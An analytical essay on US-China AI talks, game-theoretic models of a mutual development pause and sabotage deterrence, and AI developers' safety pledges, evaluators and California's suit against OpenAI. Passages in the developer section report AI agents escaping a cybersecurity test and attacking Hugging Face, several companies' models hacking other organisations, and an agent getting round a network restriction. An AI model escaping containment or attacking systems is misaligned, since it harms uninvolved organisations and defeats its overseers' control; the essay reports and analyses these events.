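At a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In its account, which War on the Rocks (2026) presents alongside China's, the US also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence."

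In mid-October China published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. It added 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. The talks had not taken place by 17 November, and neither government appears to have announced since then that they have.

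On 16 November the US Commerce Department released new limits on AI chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but could rent time on them in data centres abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such rentals would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. Exporters now need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and for any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

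The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency said only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments haven't decided which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

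On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences from 29 December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the topics. Unless the two countries extend their truce, several trade measures they have suspended, including Chinese controls on rare earths, will return on 10 January 2027.

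### One breach or two separate subjects?

Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's commerce ministry said the chip rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). So American officials can believe they are keeping every promise while Chinese officials believe the United States broke one within two months. No published text settles whether the consensus covered chips. The 2012 deal with North Korea collapsed over a similar disagreement about whether it covered satellite launches.

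China's robot controls may have been retaliation. They came two weeks after the chip rule and four months after Washington restricted some foreign-made robots, and The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them a tit-for-tat move. But China's October list came before the chip rule, and the commerce ministry justified the controls by citing the robots' military uses, without mentioning any American act as a reason. It had notified countries with which it holds regular talks on export controls, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). An analyst quoted in AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* sees the controls as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which China leads. That explanation fits the timing at least as well as retaliation does.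 If it is right, withdrawing the chip rule would not end the robot controls.

Chinese officials also have to guess at American intentions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. But Bessent's Treasury helped draft the curbs, so Beijing can't assume that one American faction wants talks and another wants pressure.

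The chip rule is unlikely to improve China's conduct, whatever China's intentions are. Its stated purpose, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten the United States. That purpose includes no demand that China could meet, so the rule gives China no more reason to comply than the sanctions of the 1990s gave Iraq. The rule may still be worth having because it denies China computing power, which would matter most if China turned out to be an exploiter. If Washington also wanted to influence China's behaviour, it could offer some licences in return for a specific step, such as sharing the results of safety tests.

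### What the incident channel can do

War on the Rocks points out that the channel and the dialogue restrain nobody and have no means of verification or enforcement, so it evaluates them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Washington used one such measure, the Cold War hotline, during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

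Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had agreed to share under the Vienna Document. A hotline also needs somebody to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is unclear from public statements who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

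Even so, the channel could help with the problem Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, in which a hidden false report leads two conditional cooperators to stop cooperating. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026. With a working channel, an official could ask about such a report before acting on it.

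Each side could also learn about the other's honesty. Suppose China independently discovers about a third of serious American AI incidents and compares them with the warnings it receives. If the United States hid half of its incidents, there would be a one in six chance that any given incident was both hidden and discovered, and over six incidents China would have about a two in three chance of catching at least one omission. A clean record would be weaker evidence of good faith if the incidents were minor, since an opportunist would report those too. A warning is the strongest evidence of good faith when it exposes a weakness the other side could exploit, but governments will be most reluctant to send such warnings. The former officials in Chow's article think talks could show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable, and Chinese negotiators can presumably see this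 as well.

Many incidents will begin in private companies, which may not tell their government promptly. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. If an American company's system caused damage in China, Beijing might assume Washington had known about it.

### Can a country with a large lead reassure its rival?

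A channel for accidents doesn't address the fear that one country will use AI to dominate the other. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do about that fear if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way in every field indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage. But a government that expected its rival to gain one might start a preventive war, even at some risk of nuclear escalation. They propose restraint, meaning that the United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

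The coming shift in power weakens most promises of this kind. How the United States behaves while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave when they could not. There might also be nobody able to punish a dominant country. Patell and Guest share Yoder's doubt that voters at home would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. If AI makes the economy grow enormously, a financial penalty that looks ruinous now may become trivial. An aggressive government could therefore accept almost any penalty available today and wait until it no longer mattered.

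Because American intentions may also change, Patell and Guest look for measures that would limit what the United States could do or gain. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and using hardware to prevent systems with certain capabilities. They also consider changes to the government's personnel, its internal rules for using AI, its most secret programmes and its war powers. Their more speculative ideas, some of which need technology that doesn't exist yet, include putting assets in escrow. China would struggle to check most of these measures. For example, a published model spec doesn't show what instructions a secret military version of the system follows.

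Uncertainty makes the task easier. In the earlier example of preventive war, an adversary certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage would tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of its turning aggressive. If China instead thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, it would tolerate up to a 40 per cent chance. The advantage might also be temporary, which would leave less time for American leaders to turn aggressive. If they had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, the cumulative chance would be about 10 per cent over two years but 40 per cent over ten.

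That margin will shrink if AI progress makes an American advantage look more likely, so reassurance is easiest before it seems urgent. American officials are sending a different message. War on the Rocks quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### How long could a mutual pause last?

If both countries stopped developing more capable AI, neither would gain the advantage it brings, but each would have to worry that the other was continuing in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, during which both continue their safety research. The payoffs, listed with the leader's first, form a prisoner's dilemma.

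| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country therefore has a 90 per cent chance of receiving 3, minus 0.2, for an expected payoff of 2.5.

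Both countries pay for monitoring that may discover a secret advance. A discovery is useful only during the response window. If the follower cheats, that window lasts until it catches up with the halted leader. If the discovery comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1. Otherwise the cheating country gets 3.2. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of a timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent.

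Better monitoring costs more, and each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's prices, that gain would pay for monitoring that discovers a secret programme once every 18 months on average. The chance of discovery then reaches 32 per cent only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

The window shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A follower starting at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The window falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, after which neither country would pay for enough monitoring. The table shows how that date changes when one assumption changes.

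| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

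These dates are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario's own risk estimates are about 80 per cent for a race and 2 per cent for a pause. With those risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the risk from a race is 28 per cent instead, cooperation is supportable for only the first few days.

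The model also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. Its monitors never raise a false alarm, each country knows the other's payoffs, and inspectors learn no military secrets. Deterrence in the model means only that a country gains nothing on average by cheating. With just enough monitoring to achieve that, a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, an advance at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Few governments would accept those odds if a successful breach meant permanent domination. The more dependable lesson is that the time to respond to cheating can run out even while the visible gap in capability between two countries stays the same.

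Gan's model is also an argument for chip controls, because slowing the follower lengthens the window. On Gan's assumptions, if China is the follower and the November rule cut off all its rented computing power, its own research would slow by about 13 per cent and it would take less than a month longer to catch up. Washington would have to weigh that gain against the damage to the talks and the incentive for China to build its own chips.

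### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a country close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each country would then hold back because it expected an attempt at dominance to fail. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they propose that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

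Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that a government may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence, and that sabotage might only delay it. A software breakthrough may leave no outward sign, unlike a missile launch, which is visible within minutes. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence partly by arguing that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building such trust.

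The table compares threatened sabotage with restraint and with a verified pause.

| | Threatened sabotage | Restraint | Verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | An attack on a nuclear power could start a war | Future leaders may not keep the promise | Restarting is within each country's own power, but may be too dangerous |
| Detection | Requires knowing when a secret project is close to success | Requires knowing what secret AI systems and rules allow | Requires counting chips and auditing data centres |
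| A false alarm leads to | An attack on a country that kept within the limits | A preventive war against a country that meant no harm | A renewed race |

The greatest weakness of sabotage seems to be the risk of attacking by mistake. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival's project breaches the limits, and intelligence agencies catch every such project but wrongly report one in ten of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of their reports would then be false. A state that attacked after every report would usually attack a country that had complied, and a country that expected this would have less reason to comply. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce mistaken attacks but give a real attempt at dominance more time to succeed.

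The threat of attack may still have some value as a last resort, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. A leader who believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control might well risk an attack, and knowing this could make the rival more cautious. But for the threat to work, a country must also believe that its ordinary AI projects are safe from attack. Covert sabotage makes that hard to believe, because a training run that fails through a software fault can look like sabotage. A country could use the incident channel to ask about such a failure.

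## How does this apply to AI developers?

An AI developer makes safety promises to its rivals, to governments and to the outside evaluators who test its models. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on safety controls, and in November OpenAI agreed on terms with four evaluators.

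Some of these promises are hard for outsiders to monitor. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI let a US government centre test their models before release. In August leading developers also accepted a voluntary framework for government review, but Fortune (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. A company will struggle to earn a public reputation by keeping a promise if the public can't see its terms.

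### How a company differs from a state

Officials can impose safety requirements on a company that they could not impose on North Korea. A court can order a company to change its conduct and fine it if it refuses. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved the change only after signing a binding agreement with the company. Among other things, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

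Many employees can also see inside a company and leave it. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. But employees often own shares in their company, so their silence isn't strong evidence that nothing is wrong. A company that sells shares must also tell investors about its risks, and it can be liable if it misleads them.

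Competition law makes agreements harder to reach between companies than between states. If several developers agreed to delay their next AI systems, they would resemble the cartel in Green and Porter's model, whose members restrict output together. American law generally forbids such agreements, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

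Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is plausible for sharing test methods or admitting evaluators, which don't keep products off the market, but a joint release timetable would be much riskier under antitrust law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight. Such a body could set common tests fairly safely, but shared limits on how fast the companies move would probably need a law or a regulator behind them.

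### The record so far

Sixteen companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. In 2025 Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

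Monitoring error could explain part of this, since a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. But a company that had done nothing would also score zero. The scores are therefore weak evidence of any company's type, and better evidence that the commitments came without a way to check them.

Two developers later made their promises depend on their rivals. In its April 2025 safety policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

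A conditional cooperator might well write such rules, but so might an opportunist, since each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable or its own lead is significant. Amodei ran Anthropic before and after its decision, so a change of leaders doesn't explain it. A better explanation is that a pledge to pause is easy to make while models are far from dangerous, but becomes hard to keep when it might soon apply. However, an opportunist that had benefited from the pledge would have dropped it at about the same time. Anthropic may have benefited, as Amodei says that many people joined the company because of its responsible practices.

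In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for more than two days. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. It also reports that Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

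Several developers then slowed down. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, paused more of its work in September after an agent got around a network restriction, and halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

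Companies with different leaders had similar failures and then took similar precautions, so changes of leadership are unlikely to explain either. Accidents explain the failures better. Meta blamed a misconfigured test by a contractor, and a company has little to gain when its model attacks a stranger. A change in payoffs explains the pauses, because after the first attacks, another would have harmed a developer more through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

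An accident can still result from a developer's choices. A company saves time and money by testing a dangerous model with weak containment, and California says OpenAI did this. Overlooking a first breach makes sense when errors are unavoidable, but in a case like this it would reward carelessness. Observers should ask what precautions a developer took as well as whether its model escaped.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A pause that follows a scandal shows that a company responds to scandals, but is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if nobody had noticed the problem.

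### An AI race in the laboratory

A developer that wants to be careful may still worry that its rivals are moving faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports how 338 online participants behaved in that position. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development, and each could see the other's previous choice, payoff and progress.

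Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. In each round two safe companies earned 1 each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the safe company earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100. If the two were level, they split it.

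A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table gives the average payoff to a company that makes the same choice in every round. The row for 30 per cent was not part of the experiment.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
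|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 30% | 59 | 48 | 85 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Only the risk that builds up over the race can make two safe companies better off than two unsafe ones. If that risk reaches a maximum of 10 per cent, both companies prefer an unsafe race to a safe one. If the maximum is between about 13 and 51 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains from unsafe development whatever the other does, though both would prefer a safe race. Above 51 per cent, a company facing a safe rival does better by staying safe too, so the choice between the safe and unsafe plans becomes an assurance game.

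But a company may be tempted to skip one test even when skipping every test would be ruinous. In a nine-round race against a rival that always stays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. If the maximum setback risk is 60 per cent, that round carries a risk of less than 7 per cent, and the company's expected payoff is about 103 instead of 59.

The researchers' predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and a separate measure of their risk appetite didn't predict their choices. The main finding comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals' unsafe moves. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 80 to 90 per cent higher if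 the rival had just done so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both companies had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's opening move. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly negative. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in the race.

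Still, the copying resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote into their policies. If developers behave similarly, evidence that their rivals are keeping to the same limits may influence them more than making an already severe penalty harsher.

### The accord and its deadlines

The White House accord could provide some of that evidence, although it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance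 by then.

These steps cost a large company very little, and an opportunist would probably take them too. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor sees anything important. The deadlines are most informative when a company misses one. Suppose observers think a company is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator or an opportunist, and that a conditional cooperator would meet a deadline 95 per cent of the time and an opportunist 85 per cent. Meeting the deadline raises the chance that the company is a conditional cooperator only from 50 to 53 per cent, but missing it lowers the chance to 25 per cent.

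### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and said the work supported its commitments under the accord.

Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate, and plans to study in 2027 how the company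 uses them when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Giving Apollo's evaluators access is a more credible signal from OpenAI than hiring an auditor, because it risks the evaluators finding and publishing something embarrassing. But OpenAI keeps considerable control. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

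Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule also usefully limits OpenAI's control, because if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then weigh the refusal as evidence, even though they never see the information itself.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators, but he argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. He later made a similar complaint about developers in general in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and attributed the retreat partly to their need to protect intellectual property.

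Narrow access also hurts an honest developer. Suppose observers think a developer is equally likely to be honest or to be hiding a serious fault, and evaluators find 60 per cent of the faults in the areas they can examine. If they can examine half of the places where a fault could be, a clean report raises confidence in the developer from 50 to 59 per cent. If they can examine 90 per cent of them, confidence rises to 68 per cent. An honest developer should therefore be willing to make some concessions for wider access, while an opportunist will look for reasons to restrict it. Trade secrets give both a plausible reason to refuse, so a refusal alone doesn't prove much.

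### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its evaluators. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit seeks penalties and a court order requiring safer testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

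The suit costs California legal fees, and losing would be embarrassing. But an elected attorney general might still sue for the publicity, so the filing is weak evidence of a strong case. The suit matters more because a court can compel a company to produce documents that rivals and evaluators would never see. This may take time, since the complaint says OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

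OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that a company spokesman said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories had found. Even if true, this wouldn't excuse poor precautions, but it raises a problem for deterrence. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If developers conclude that they will be sued only if they admit failures, their expected penalty will depend more on what they disclose than on how carefully they test. In the earlier compliance inequality, a careful and open company would then still face a high chance of punishment.

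### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time.

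Anthropic also won't use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until two weeks after training it, though it will still allow safety research during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

If the delay is real, rivals can use the time to catch up with Anthropic or pull ahead. But an opportunist could easily have made the same announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it had released new models on 9 November as usual. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

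The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, before Amodei's essay. In it, Anthropic told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The company could face legal penalties for a false statement in the prospectus, so the statement commits it in a way that an essay doesn't. The earlier disclosure also means that the essay added less news than the headlines suggested. Employees can judge the delay better than investors can, because they can see whether their colleagues have really changed jobs.

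### Stronger agreements between developers

In September, one company made a promise about evaluators and a rival followed, as GRIT would predict. Both promises then became weaker, perhaps because "employee-like" could mean many things. A matched pledge should state how many evaluators a company will admit, which systems they can examine and what they can publish.

A developer's pledge to slow down shouldn't depend on every rival joining. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Suppose a developer has five main rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a delay. A pledge that needs all five has about a 33 per cent chance of taking effect, while one that needs at least four has about a 74 per cent chance. The developer could instead delay by one week for each rival that joins, so that a single refusal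 wouldn't release it from the whole promise. Because of competition law, it would be safer for a regulator to propose such terms than for the companies to arrange them privately.

The same evaluators could work at several companies. Each developer would then learn from a party it already trusts whether the others had kept their promises. This would help against both cheating and false rumours. To confirm Anthropic's delay, for example, an evaluator would only need to see that no large pretraining run had started before January, and could report this without revealing anything about the model. Developers would also need common measures. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI can surpass humans, and would track capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate this measure differently, so each could claim to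 be below the limit by its own method.

Penalties for breaking a promise should start small and grow. If a company missed a deadline in the accord, the government could publish that fact. If the company still hadn't complied a month later, it could lose access to government contracts. Serious or concealed breaches might lead to large fines or a temporary ban on training bigger models, which would require legislation. A company that promptly reports its own breach should face a much lighter penalty, because otherwise companies will report fewer breaches to regulators.

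A company that pauses or loses permissions also needs to know how it can resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart the paused work when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its progress. In both cases, the company judges itself. A better agreement would name the tests a model must pass and have an outside evaluator confirm the results. Rivals could then see that a company that restarted was still keeping the agreement.

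### When a lead is worth more than trust

All these measures except the fines and bans depend on companies wanting others to trust them later. A developer that expects to pull far ahead may not care about that trust. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to an opportunist, and a breach followed by permanent retaliation is worth 14. If the breach also brings a lead worth more than 16, the opportunist will break its promise even though nobody will trust it again.

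A law can reverse that choice. Suppose the lead is worth 40, so the breach is worth 54 in total. The expected legal penalty must then exceed 24, so the penalty itself must exceed 48 if regulators catch half of all breaches, or about 27 if they catch nine-tenths. But suppose a company thinks the lead would be worth 1,000, because it expects to dominate the world economy. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be almost 2,000, and a company can't pay more than it owns. It might also expect to be too powerful to punish by then.

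In that case the law has to prevent the breach or reduce the size of the lead. Amodei's proposals would do both to some extent. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. That would reduce the advantage of developing such a model first, and each company would know that its American rivals faced the same wait. A company could still try to satisfy only the letter of such a law. Mowshowitz suspects that developers would write one risk report for regulators and keep a franker one for themselves, so inspectors would need access to internal documents. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who would face similar rules only if the two governments agreed on them.

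Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture based on fear-mongering". The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, but the public is watching the AI debate and is wary of the industry.

A company also risks little by asking for regulation it doubts will pass, so the details of what it asks for are better evidence than the request itself. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier developers, and wants states to remain free to impose stricter ones. He also says that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. These terms would expose Anthropic to more legal risk than most companies would choose, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture. In October, however, a draft bill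 that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.
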